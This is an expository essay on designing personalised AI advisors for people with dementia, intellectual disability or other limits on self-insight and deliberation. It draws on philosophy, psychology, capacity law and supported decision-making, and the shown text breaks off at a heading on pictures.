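# Personalised AI advice for people with low self-insight or limited capacity for extended deliberation

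## What current designs for personalised advice ask of the user

A personalised AI advisor bases its advice on the user's own values and circumstances. A generic advisor applies one doctrine that its makers chose in advance, such as utilitarianism or Catholic teaching, to everyone. Philosophers first worked on personalised advisors mainly as aids to moral choice, and large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have since made them seem feasible. The same designs could help people decide about a job offer, a course of treatment or a move in old age.

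A personalised advisor has to learn the user's values, and designers mostly rely on the user to supply them. This assumes that the user can state what matters to them and then discuss it at some length. Many people cannot do one or the other. Dementia, intellectual disability, illness, exhaustion and poor reading can all make it difficult, as can the common tendency to be wrong about oneself. Stating what matters requires self-insight, which is how accurately a person can report their own values, motives, feelings and likely reactions. Discussing it at length requires extended deliberation, which is the weighing of reasons over many steps or conversational turns while keeping the earlier ones in mind. An assistant for people who are short of either ability needs a different design.

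### Three designs

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would help people act on their own moral principles. For example, someone who cares about the environment may throw an empty cup in the wrong bin because they do not know what it is made of or where it should go. The user would enter moral criteria, which may be values, goals or principles. The software would then gather facts about the situation and recommend the option that best meets those criteria, if necessary ranking the other options below it. Its advice would therefore tell users what they ought to do if they hold the principles they entered. Giubilini and Savulescu would also add some fixed limits, so that the system never recommends killing or stealing.

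Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that most people have no moral theory, and that many people with definite values cannot formulate them. They suggest that the software could ask what the user thinks is right in various circumstances, store the answers and derive rules from them for later use. Before a restaurant search, for example, it might offer animal welfare and fair trade as possible criteria and remember which one the user picked. This is easier than writing down one's principles, but it still relies on self-report, and the software accepts the answers as given. A later paper, *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, builds on the idea with several language models working together.

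Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this user does too little. After entering their values, the user only has to accept or refuse the result, without understanding how it follows, and nothing prompts them to reconsider the values themselves. Lara and Deckers's own assistant starts without a list of values. The user proposes a solution to a conflict, and the assistant questions it in stages, roughly as Socrates questioned his companions. It asks whether the facts support the judgement, what the user means by a contested word such as "person", whether the conclusion follows, and whether it fits the principle the user relied on a moment ago. It would also bring in relevant points from the main ethical theories and common sense. Sensors could warn the user about short sleep, a missed meal or exhaustion, all of which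 impair deliberation, but the conversation would be just as long.

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) describes a virtual assistant called SocrAI and acknowledges that its rebuttals will confuse people, often lead them to give up what they believed, and often be unpleasant. Lara hopes that the satisfactions of an examined life make up for this, but he accepts that only people who already see some worth in such a life will be willing to take part. An interview in Nautilus noted that nobody had yet developed the assistant commercially, although some companies had approached Lara.

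In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give a serious argument for putting up with the discomfort. They distinguish being told something, as when a friend says it is raining, from being prompted to look for yourself, as when the friend points at the window. An advisor that only tells people what to do invites them to stop using their own judgement, which may then weaken, so Landes and colleagues favour Socratic designs. But they also observe that people's patience, knowledge and abilities limit what they can learn by looking for themselves, whereas people can take someone else's word about things far beyond their own reach. This limit matters much more for a user with very little patience or memory than for the students and professionals whom such papers seem to have in mind.

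The Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang proposes the most recent of the three designs in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025). The AI advisor collects information through questionnaires or interviews, possibly with records of online behaviour and data from wearable devices. It uses this information to build one model of the user as they are now and another of the person they would like to be, their "aspirational self". If the user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked, the advisor compares the two models and gives the answer that it predicts will do most to narrow the gap between them. That answer depends on whether the user aspires to strict vegetarianism or only to eating more thoughtfully.

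Suppose the user rejects the advice and disowns the aspiration behind it. Lang sees three possible explanations: the model was wrong from the start, the user has really changed, or the model is right and the user is denying a value because it has become hard to live up to or because they lack self-knowledge. An advisor that could tell these cases apart would solve what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem, which is deciding when to hold to a user's earlier values and when to follow new ones.

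His solution is co-reasoning, a continuing exchange in which the user and advisor give reasons and challenge each other's claims about the user's values. The advisor might ask a lapsed utilitarian what he felt on hearing that he should give his money away, why the theory no longer seems right to him, and whether earlier aspirations also felt too demanding before he met them. The advisor cannot veto anything, but it can decline to revise its models until the user gives a good enough explanation, and it asks for more explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. If the evidence is inconclusive, it waits and leaves its models unchanged.

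All three are philosophical proposals, and none reports a trial with users. Lang acknowledges at the end of his paper that further work is needed on how to design for people with "very low self-insight or limited capacity for protracted dialectic".

### The demands side by side

| The user has to | Giubilini and Savulescu | Lara and Deckers | Lang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report values truly | Yes; all the advice rests on it | Less so; questioning may correct a first judgement | Yes, at the start and again in any dispute |
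| Remember earlier turns | Hardly; the software stores the answers | Yes, through a chain of questions | Yes, and also what they valued months ago |
| Tolerate challenge | Only when the advice is unwelcome | Throughout | Often, and most of all after a change of mind |
| Give reasons | No | For each judgement | For each disputed claim about their values |

Giubilini and Savulescu's design needs little conversation, but it relies on whatever the user enters. Lang points out that an advisor which relies on testimony alone is open to deception and to poor self-insight, and his main protection is more conversation. So neither design suits a person who cannot report their values well and also cannot talk for long.

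Some details of co-reasoning seem less suitable for these users. Lang suggests that if a user claims "never" to have held a value, the system's model of them is probably wrong, whereas if they "no longer" hold it, they have probably changed. He states that this distinction assumes the user is truthful and has enough self-insight. It also assumes memory, since a person who has forgotten an old conviction may sincerely deny ever having had it. The requirement to give a reason for a sudden change is more troubling. It seems fair between two articulate people, but if a user cannot explain a real change of mind, it may never get into the model.

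Besides argument, Lang counts a user's testimony as evidence, and he would count feelings too. If users feel they have betrayed themselves, that suggests they still hold the old value, while feeling estranged from it suggests they no longer do. He also wants to use data other than testimony, though his paper deals mainly with testimony. A designer could build on these kinds of evidence for users who say little, but the result would not be co-reasoning in the full sense, in which both sides are expected to give reasons.

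### Two limits, separately and together

Low self-insight and a limited capacity for extended deliberation are easy to run together, because dementia can bring both. They come apart often enough.

A person can have poor self-insight and still be able to deliberate at length. For example, a fifty-year-old barrister might tell his advisor that his family comes first, even though he has worked eleven of the last twelve weekends. He has a very good reason for each weekend and will happily discuss his priorities for hours.

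A woman two days out of major surgery is in the opposite position. She wants to recover at home rather than in a rehabilitation unit. She has disliked institutions for thirty years, and she is right about herself. But she can follow perhaps two sentences before she drifts off. She can give a true answer to one short question, but in a Socratic dialogue she will give up, or agree with something just to be left alone.

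A person can have both limits at once. A man with moderate dementia, for example, might insist that he cooks for himself every day when nobody has used his stove for months. Arguing with him would not help, because he loses track of an explanation before it ends.

The barrister and the surgical patient present an advisor with different problems. The barrister says a lot with confidence, but some of it is false, and the transcript would not show which parts. Further questions may only lead him to give more plausible reasons. The surgical patient says very little, and although what she says is sound, a poorly designed system would treat her silence as indifference. A remedy for one can easily harm the other, since the obvious check on the barrister is to press him about the weekends, and the patient cannot bear that kind of questioning. Neither limit amounts to a lack of decision-making capacity,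 which law and medicine judge for a particular decision at a particular time.

### How well anyone knows themselves

It would be convenient if low self-insight were a rare condition that a designer could screen for. The psychological evidence is against it.

Nisbett and Wilson's classic *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviews experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own behaviour, and concludes that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study, passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation work out a plausible cause for their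 choice, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely report it.

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson's strong conclusion objected that they never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of data from one related study also found clear signs that participants had some access to what had influenced them. The critics thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people have this access than whether they have it at all. That seems right, and the narrower lesson for designers is that a person's explanation of a choice is weaker evidence than the choice itself.

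Later experiments on "choice blindness" show the same thing more vividly. In the first, published in *Science* in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and around a quarter counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had.

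In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the experiment with moral opinions, which are closer than faces to what an advisor asks about. They had 160 people fill in a questionnaire about moral principles or current issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements so that each participant's ratings expressed the opposite view. When participants went back over their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for it. These were healthy volunteers in a brief survey with nothing at stake, so the figure should not be applied to a decision about where to live. But a user's agreement with an advisor's list of their values is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, and even a fluent defence of the list does not prove it correct.

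Other people are sometimes better judges of someone's personality than that person is, according to the psychologist Simine Vazire. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes her method, which is to compare the accuracy of people's views of their own personality with the accuracy of their friends' and relatives' views. Her model predicts that people should judge themselves more accurately on traits that are hard to observe from outside, such as a tendency to worry, but that others should be more accurate on traits that carry a strong judgement of worth, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake when they rate themselves on these. *Who Knows What About a Person* (Vazire, 2010) tested the model on 165 people, who rated themselves, received ratings from friends and strangers, and then took behavioural tests. The results fitted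 the model. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire added that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality, with some people overrating themselves and others underrating themselves. People close to them gave generous ratings, often higher than the self-ratings, but still ranked them in a realistic order.

The textbook chapter *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, from W. W. Norton, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted participants' overt behaviour, including how assertive and talkative they would be, more accurately than the participants themselves in nearly every comparison. According to the same chapter, people have the best insight into their own emotions. *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves*, by Vazire and Carlson, describes self-perceptions as largely accurate but with important omissions,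 some due to lack of information and some to motivated distortion.

All this research concerns traits and behaviour. None of it measures whether people report their *values* correctly, and an independent measure of values is hard to imagine. Still, read cautiously, the research suggests giving the user most authority over how something feels and finding a second source on what the user is likely to do.

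Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, question whether users have a fixed set of values to report at all. They argue that people construct their moral preferences as needed, from the situation and the options in front of them, so no one is ever free enough of bias to enter their "true" values. They consider this variability useful, since someone with rigid priorities would cope badly with new situations. Users could update their entries by hand, but they probably wouldn't notice that their values had shifted until they had acted on outdated advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports much the same objection, that experience, culture and social norms keep reshaping what people value.

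If Liu and colleagues are even partly right, some of what looks like poor self-insight is an accurate report of a value that has changed. Designers can act on this without settling the philosophical questions. The assistant's value profile (its working record of what a user cares about) should include the source of each entry, how uncertain it is and, ideally, when and in what circumstances the user said it.

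### Where the limits are most marked

Some groups are affected far more than others. The figures below overlap, so they can't be added together. A designer also can't tell from a diagnosis what a particular person can do at a given time.

*Dementia and mild cognitive impairment.* The World Health Organization estimated that 57 million people had dementia in 2021. Mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves daily life largely intact, is more common. Jennifer Manly and colleagues estimated in 2022, from a national sample of about 3,500 Americans aged 65 and over, that 10 per cent had dementia and a further 22 per cent had mild impairment. Memory for earlier turns in a conversation is often the first ability to decline. Many people with dementia also underestimate their own difficulties, which affects their reports of what they need more than their reports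 of what they like.

The usual estimate that about 1 per cent of the world's population has an intellectual disability comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by Pallab Maulik and colleagues. People with intellectual disabilities typically struggle with long or abstract exchanges. Their self-insight varies too much from person to person to assume any particular level by default.

*Alexithymia* is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. It affects roughly one adult in ten, and a 2019 review by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues found it in about half of autistic people and 5 per cent of comparison groups. It is the nearest thing to low self-insight alone, since a person with it may reason very well and still be unable to answer "how would you feel about that?"

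During acute illness, fever, pain, sedatives and lost sleep all shorten how long a person can think something through. The extreme case is delirium, a sudden confusion that comes and goes over hours. In 2020, Kate Gibb and colleagues pooled studies of medical wards and found delirium in 23 per cent of inpatients.

In the OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills, with data from 2022 and 2023, 26 per cent of adults across the member countries scored at or below the lowest literacy level, meaning they can manage short, simple texts at most. Low literacy is separate from low self-insight and from limited capacity for extended deliberation. But if an assistant works only through text, reading uses up the attention these adults need for the decision, and they will seem less able to deliberate than they are. Using speech instead removes much of this problem.

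The limits also differ in how long they last. Exhaustion passes with rest, and the effects of acute illness and delirium usually lift within days or weeks, though some patients recover slowly or incompletely. Some people with mild cognitive impairment test as normal again a year or two later. Dementia gets worse over the years, but its effects also vary within a day. Intellectual disability is lifelong and alexithymia tends to persist, although practice and a well-chosen format can affect what a person is able to do. Literacy can improve with teaching. Where the limit is temporary and the decision can wait, it may be best for the assistant to stop and resume the next day.

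### Rosa

Rosa, a hypothetical 78-year-old woman with mild cognitive impairment, is deciding whether to give up her home for sheltered housing, where she would have a small flat of her own in a building with an alarm system and a manager on call. She tires after a few questions, and her reasons change from day to day. On Monday she mentions the stairs, on Wednesday she talks about the garden she would miss, and by the weekend she says she doesn't want anyone to worry about her.

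Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would get through its questions if there were only a few, but it would then base its rules on the answers she happened to give that day. The Socratic assistant would point out that her reason on Wednesday conflicts with her reason on Monday and invite her to reconcile them, at about the point where she wants to stop. Lang's advisor would notice the shifts and ask her to explain them. If she could not, it would leave its models unchanged, which is prudent if they were good but preserves a mistake if they were not.

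Rosa may know what she wants even though her reasons keep changing. Healthy people's reasons are also unreliable, as with the stockings and the photographs, and only look steadier because nobody asks for them three times in a week. Rosa may have one settled wish and several ways of explaining it, she may have two wishes that truly conflict, or she may be answering a slightly different question each day. To find out, someone would have to check whether her answer changes along with her reasons.

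## Finding out how much support a decision calls for

Rosa's reasons for moving or staying change through the week, and her family may well wonder whether she can still decide such things. That question is too broad to answer, because she may be quite able to choose between two flats she has visited but get lost in the terms of a lease, and she may manage both better before lunch. An assistant can more usefully find out how well she can make this decision when it is explained this way at this time of day, and what would help her.

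Health professionals often judge capacity in general rather than for a particular decision. In focus groups for *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, participants described colleagues who treat decision-making capacity as something a patient either has or lacks altogether, and who use "capacity" and "cognition" interchangeably. One participant could not recall any client whom the team had judged capable of making one decision but not another. The worry was that staff would apply the result of one assessment to every later decision. Software could make this worse, since a profile that lists a user as "impaired" would affect every later conversation.

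A test score is not much better than a label for judging how much support a decision calls for. *Going home?*, a study of people with dementia leaving hospital, found that those with lower scores on a common test of memory and thinking were more likely to lack capacity, but that the score could not settle whether any individual had it. Different decisions also require different abilities. In *Decisional Capacity*, Vig (2024) distinguishes the capacity to make medical decisions from the capacity to manage money, which includes knowing what one owns, being able to pay a bill, and having the judgement to resist a swindler. Rosa could be very easy to swindle and still know where she wants to live.

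### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, builds this into law. To make a decision, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. *Unreasonable reasons* explains that a mental impairment must cause any inability to do these things, and that the test concerns how a person decides, however unwise the result may look to others. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held, in *A Local Authority v JB*, that assessors should ask whether the person can make the decision before they ask about an impairment.

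To *understand* her decision, Rosa would have to grasp that moving means giving up the house, roughly what each choice would cost, and what help she could expect in each place, but not every clause of the tenancy. She has to *retain* these points only long enough to decide, because remembering information for a short time can be enough under the Act. If she forgets on Wednesday what she heard on Monday, that does not count against her if someone can tell her again. She can *communicate* her decision by any means, including a nod.

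The requirement to *use or weigh* information is the hardest to judge from outside. If Rosa says the garden matters more to her than the risk of a fall on the stairs, an assessor who disagrees may mistakenly conclude that she hasn't weighed the fall. Her changing reasons don't show that she can't weigh things either, because she might give the stairs and the garden different weights on different days, as many people do before a move.

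*Supported Decision Making in South America* distinguishes three grounds on which the law has taken decisions away from people: their diagnosis, the outcomes of their earlier decisions, and their decision-making skills. The Act relies mainly on skills. An assistant could easily start using the other two by treating slow, misspelt typing as a sign of dementia, or a strange choice as proof that the user did not understand.

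The Act also presumes that people have capacity, and section 1(3) forbids anyone to treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed. In practice, people often get no such help. *Going home?* found very little of it in the hospitals it studied. It mentions one referral to a speech and language department, which was for communication in general and not for the decision. Guidance for staff varies a good deal, so a designer has no agreed checklist to copy. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* found only three recommendations in a clear majority of the documents it reviewed: make information accessible, help with communication, and involve other people.

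### How people support a decision

In supported decision-making, others help a person understand, weigh and communicate a choice that remains the person's own. The most developed account of how to do this is the La Trobe framework, from La Trobe University in Australia. *Development of an evidence-based practice framework to guide decision making support* (Douglas and Bigby, 2018) describes its seven steps, which supporters may repeat, overlap or take out of order.

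A case from bioethics shows what the steps involve. Jack, a successful oncologist, has mild cognitive impairment caused by Alzheimer's disease, and his doctor expects it to become dementia within three or four years. His husband has died, he has no adult children and he does not speak to his siblings, but he has friends he trusts. He still manages his own affairs but needs longer to learn and process anything new. The Penn Memory Center uses the term "marginal capacity" for people like Jack, who may struggle to weigh pros and cons or keep several facts in mind but do not simply lack capacity.

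Supporters begin by knowing the person, and Jack's friends have known him for years, which gives them an advantage over any professional. Next they identify and describe the decision. Jack wants help with two decisions, planning his estate and moving to a retirement community that provides care. He prefers his friend Yolanda to help with money and his friend Michael to help with housing. Michael then has to understand what Jack wants from a home, and together they fit those wishes to constraints such as cost and vacancies. The friends offer to come to meetings, write short summaries afterwards and, to help with his memory, explain the relevant facts again when Jack is about to choose.

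The supporters also consider whether the decision needs a formal legal process, such as appointing a guardian. Jack's decision does not need one. They help him make the decision and the smaller ones that depend on it, and then help him carry it out, finding an advocate if necessary. Jack and his friends put their arrangement in writing so that his doctors know who is helping him and with what, and review it as his condition changes.

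Sometimes the person knows too little about the options to have a preference. In *Support for Decision Making*, Bigby and Douglas (2015) describe Jane, a composite drawn from their research, who has an intellectual disability and lives alone in her late mother's deteriorating house. In one version, her sister becomes her guardian and decides that Jane must move. In the other, Jane says she is happy where she is, and her supporters realise that she has never lived anywhere else. They take her to see new apartments, visit friends in shared homes, and arrange weekends in several kinds of housing. After about a year she rents a nearby flat with support on call, and three years later she sells the house. More questions in the first week would not have produced that answer, because she had not yet tried the alternatives. Rosa, too, might learn more from two nights in the sheltered flat than from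 any conversation about it.

Bigby and Douglas also distinguish three kinds of decision. Some decisions a person makes with some help. In shared decisions, a supporter helps to interpret and balance the person's preferences. In substitute decisions, a supporter moderates those preferences to avoid serious harm that the person cannot appreciate. The same person may make all three kinds in a week. Jane makes the first kind when she buys her usual expensive tea after her sister has explained that a cheaper brand would leave more money for fruit, and nobody needs to share that decision with her.

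The evidence for the framework is mostly qualitative. Douglas and Bigby reviewed 54 papers, which they considered a weak body of research, and drew on seven studies of their own with 52 adults with cognitive disabilities and 75 supporters. Randomised trials were still under way when they wrote. They designed the framework for people with intellectual disability or brain injury, whose abilities are broadly stable, so using it for Jack goes beyond its original purpose. Diller (2025), in *Decision-Making Supports and Cognitive Decline*, similarly argues that American statutes centre on formal agreements with chosen supporters, but that people who are losing abilities need more, including a planning process that records their values early and combines support now with instructions for later. *Supported Decision-Making in Persons With Dementia* calls the practice "rudimentary" for this group and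 notes that it plays little part in treatment decisions.

Human supporters are also an imperfect standard. Casey, Trayer and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults*, reviewed 81 papers on people with intellectual disabilities. Some described support workers who ignored a client's suggestion, steered the client towards a particular answer, or offered a choice while already doing what they had planned. In a survey about contraception, parents and staff said they supported the woman's decision, though she rarely had the final say. An assistant that learned from transcripts of ordinary support would learn these habits too.

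### The dispute over Article 12

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone else may decide for a person when supporters have done everything well and still cannot find out what the person wants, or when the person wants something that will do them serious harm. The dispute concerns Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, under which people with disabilities enjoy legal capacity "on an equal basis with others" and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it.

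The UN committee that monitors the convention reads this as a ban on substitute decision-making. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), it tells states to abolish such regimes and replace them with support. It pressed Finland, Canada and the European Union on this point in 2025, according to the International Disability Alliance (*IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations*, 2025). The committee argues that denying legal force to someone's decisions all but denies that they are a person before the law, and that doing so because of a disability is discrimination. It objects to functional tests like the English one for the same reason, and adds that they assume an assessor can see accurately into someone else's mind. If supporters cannot establish what a person wants even after serious effort, the committee says they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and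 preferences rather than on a judgement about their best interests.

The opposing view accepts the duty to support but allows substitute decisions as a last resort. The book *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* defends it with three hard cases. Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, loves Beethoven and forms close relationships, but she has a severe cognitive disability and cannot speak. Alex has an intellectual disability and refuses dental treatment out of a fear from childhood abuse. Fine food is one of the joys of his life, but without treatment he will lose his teeth, and he seems to believe that they will heal by themselves. Jess has advanced dementia and lives with the son she has always favoured. He locks her in the laundry under the house, and she does not object. The police find her there, malnourished and soiled.

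Some writers on this side say that people inevitably decide for others in such cases, and that the law should admit it. Other writers treat preventing harm as an exception. The book itself argues that human rights depend on one another, so protecting Jess's right to decide while she starves does not uphold her rights as a whole.

In Sesha's case the two sides may differ less than they seem to. Someone who has watched her for years and acts on the best interpretation of what she would like is doing much the same as a conscientious surrogate. Alex's case is harder, because he has two strong wishes and an interpreter has to pick one. Bigby (2019) says that when a person's will and preferences conflict, supporters should turn to the person's rights, but Alex's right to refuse treatment conflicts with his right to health. The last-resort view seems right about Jess. The committee's defenders can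 answer that ordinary laws against abuse would free her from the laundry without a guardian, but somebody would still have to decide where she sleeps that night, and she would probably choose her son's house.

The committee has a point, though, that last resorts tend to be used before other options have been tried. In 2025 it was still concerned about the large number of people under guardianship in Finland. Casey and colleagues cite clinical psychologists who felt that their workplaces presumed incapacity, with staff protecting people when they could have been helping them to choose.

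A designer does not need to resolve this dispute. Both sides accept that people are owed support, which an assistant can provide. They disagree about who may decide when support has failed, but neither side would give that power to a chatbot.

### A procedure for the assistant

An assistant can therefore do most of its work without assessing anyone's capacity. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* argues that good support does not strictly require a capacity assessment. A person who forgets things needs reminding and a person who cannot find words needs help communicating, and a legal test will not show how to do either. The article mentions CODEMamb, a German tool that staff use to observe how someone with dementia communicates and adapt their own conversation accordingly.

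The assistant should offer everyone simpler formats from the start, such as short sentences, speech as well as text, points presented one at a time, and a summary to keep. Anyone who doesn't want them can turn them off. If the assistant offers them only after it detects a difficulty, some people who need them will go without, and others will feel that a machine has judged them.

Next, users should be able to set their own preferences for help. Rosa might ask for two questions at a sitting, in the morning, with or without her niece in the room. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* found that only a few English guidance documents advise asking people what support they want. The settings should be easy to change, because someone who wants no help now may want it later.

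Then the assistant checks whether the user understands this particular decision. Asking "Do you understand?" is of little use. *Reliability of self‐report versus the capacity to consent to treatment instrument* studied people with metastatic cancer and concluded that patients' confidence in their ability to make medical decisions does not establish that they have it. Some patients who seemed unimpaired in the clinic did poorly on an objective assessment. It is better to ask about the details of the decision, such as "If you took the flat, what would happen to your house?" If Rosa says she would keep the house for weekends, the assistant should assume that it explained badly, put the point another way and ask again. It can tell her that its explanation was unclear, which makes the question feel less like a test.

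For any significant decision, the assistant should ask again on another day and at another time of day. If Rosa chooses the flat on Monday morning, on Wednesday afternoon and again at the weekend, it matters much less that her reasons change. If her answer changes too, perhaps because she is tired in the afternoons, it is sensible to keep the decision open while she tries the flat out. Being asked twice can suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the assistant should ask everyone twice about big decisions and tell them that it does.

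The assistant should pass some questions to people. If Rosa still cannot say what the move involves after several attempts at different times, or a relative disputes her ability to sign the tenancy, she may need a formal assessment by someone such as a doctor or social worker. A clinician can meet Rosa, try another approach, and be made to justify the conclusion before a court. Human assessors are still far from reliable. The Alzheimer's Association's *Assessing Decision Making Capacities in Older Adults* cites a 1997 study in which experienced clinicians agreed about the capacity of people with mild Alzheimer's disease 56 per cent of the time. The assistant can help by recording what it told Rosa, in what form and when, and what she replied, without adding a verdict on her capacity.

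All of this is inferred from human practice. It still needs testing with an assistant in place of the human supporter.

### Language models as judges of capacity

Since clinicians disagree so much, a designer might hope that a language model would do better. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had sent to one hospital for assessment. Nearly half had dementia. For each person, a board of a forensic doctor, a psychiatrist and a neurologist had recommended full guardianship, one of three other legal measures, or no guardianship. Specialists rewrote the files as anonymous summaries that left out any wording that revealed the board's recommendation. Each model then received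 every summary with the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code and chose one of the five outcomes.

The best of the three models, Gemini, matched the board in 86.3 per cent of cases, though the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. These figures are respectable, but the board had recommended full guardianship for 154 of the 234 people, so a program that always gave that answer would have matched it in 66 per cent of cases.

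The models did worst on cases under Article 408 of the code, which lets people who cannot manage because of old age, disability or serious illness ask for guardianship themselves. The board recommended this in 27 cases, and the models agreed in only about eight of them (30 per cent). Most often they recommended full guardianship instead, on grounds of mental disorder. Aydogan and colleagues think the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and poor functioning and too little to the abilities a person still had. They also acknowledge a flaw in the test. Article 408 depends on the person's own request, but the summaries didn't say whether there had been one, because the court files did not reliably record it. The summaries therefore lacked information about what the person wanted, and a newer model would lack it too, as would any assistant that judged a user from records alone.

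Two safeguards a designer might rely on did little here. When the researchers reran every case about a month later, the models gave the same answer 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so asking twice would mostly repeat the mistake. Reviewers also checked whether each output recommended full guardianship without clear justification or without enough consideration of milder measures. They flagged four of the 702 outputs, although the models had got dozens of the Article 408 judgements wrong, so most of the mistakes evidently came with a rationale that reviewers found acceptable.

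In a small side study, two specialists changed their minds about 6.7 per cent of cases with a model's help and 13.3 per cent without it. Aydogan and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign of greater consistency, but it could equally mean that the specialists deferred to the model. The models also had summaries of three medical examinations, whereas an assistant would usually have a few lines of chat.

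### What a warning flag is worth

A more modest system would ignore legal categories and flag users who seem to need protection, perhaps because they contradict themselves or lose track of the conversation. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 users need protection, and that the system flags 80 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). Both percentages are invented, and generous for a judgement based on chat.

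Of the 50 users who need protection, the detector finds 40 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950 users, which is 95 people. Only 40 of the 135 flags are therefore correct, or about 30 per cent. The detector is not especially bad, but users who need no protection are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

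The proportion depends heavily on who the users are. Vig gives rates of incapacity of under 3 per cent among healthy older people, 20 per cent in mild cognitive impairment and 26 per cent among medical inpatients. Incapacity is not quite the same as needing protection, but the rates give an idea of the range. With the same detector, the results per 1,000 users would be:

| Users | In need | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
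|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older people (taking 3%) | 30 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| The example above (5%) | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| People with mild cognitive impairment (20%) | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Medical inpatients (26%) | 260 | 208 | 74 | 74% |

Even on a hospital ward, a quarter of the flags would be wrong. In the original example, specificity would have to rise from 90 per cent to about 99.5 per cent for nine flags in ten to be right, with sensitivity unchanged. Running the detector twice and acting only when both runs raise a flag would help if its errors were independent, but a detector that misreads someone's dialect or dry humour once will misread it again.

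What the assistant may do with a flag depends on how much harm a wrong flag would do. If the assistant offers a shorter explanation or suggests coming back in the morning, the 95 people flagged by mistake lose a few seconds saying no. If it hides an option, delays a request or alerts the family, those 95 people lose some control over their own lives so that 40 can be protected, and the 10 whom the detector missed still go unprotected. A flag is therefore enough reason to offer help but not to restrict anyone's choice, and users who ask for help should get it even if they haven't been flagged.

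## Asking about values in ways that demand little

An assistant that knows how Rosa likes to be helped still has to find out what she cares about. If it asked, "What matters most to you in a home?", she would have to think of everything a home can offer, compare those things in her head, and put her answer into words. She might well just name something that had come up recently. Researchers have tried several easier ways of asking people with dementia or an intellectual disability, though usually a person asked the questions rather than a chatbot.

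### Questions and ratings

Open questions don't suggest answers, so Rosa can bring up something that no list would have included. But they demand the most memory and language.

Yes-or-no questions can produce misleading answers, even though they seem easier to answer. According to *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, people with intellectual disabilities commonly agree with whatever the question proposes (acquiescence), pick the last option mentioned (recency bias) or say no to everything. They may also forget the question while working out the answer, especially if the sentence is complicated. *Can you tell people’s cognitive ability level from their response patterns* reports a similar pattern in surveys of wider populations, where respondents with lower cognitive ability agree more, contradict themselves more and give more random answers.

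Not everyone accepts that acquiescence is a trait of the person. *Questioning the answer* discusses work by Rapley and Antaki, who closely examined interviews with people with intellectual disabilities and argued that the answers may depend as much on how someone asks as on who replies. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* supports this somewhat, reporting that more demanding questions bring more biased answers. Designers don't have to settle the dispute, because the question is the part they can change.

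One simple check is to ask the opposite question as well. Suppose Rosa likes to be agreeable. If she puts company first, she says yes to "Would you like people around at lunch?" nine times in ten, and if she puts privacy first, she still says yes eight times in ten. An assistant that starts out 50 per cent confident that she puts company first should rise only to 53 per cent after a yes, but fall to 33 per cent after a no, because a no is rarer and so more informative. Suppose she says yes, and then also says yes to "Would you like to eat on your own?" If she is equally agreeable about this question, the two answers cancel and the assistant returns to 50 per cent, whereas a program that only counted yeses would record two firm preferences.

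Ratings ask the person to turn a feeling into a position on a scale, which is an odd task even for someone who is well. Complex scales are often hard for people with cognitive limitations, as are questions about frequency, time or anything abstract. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial with people with intellectual disabilities, used only "Yes", "Somewhat" and "No", and the interviewers showed everyone these answers on cards before they began. Limiting the answers to three loses some detail. Any user can also rate everything as important, which leaves the assistant knowing very little about what they would give up.

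### Pictures

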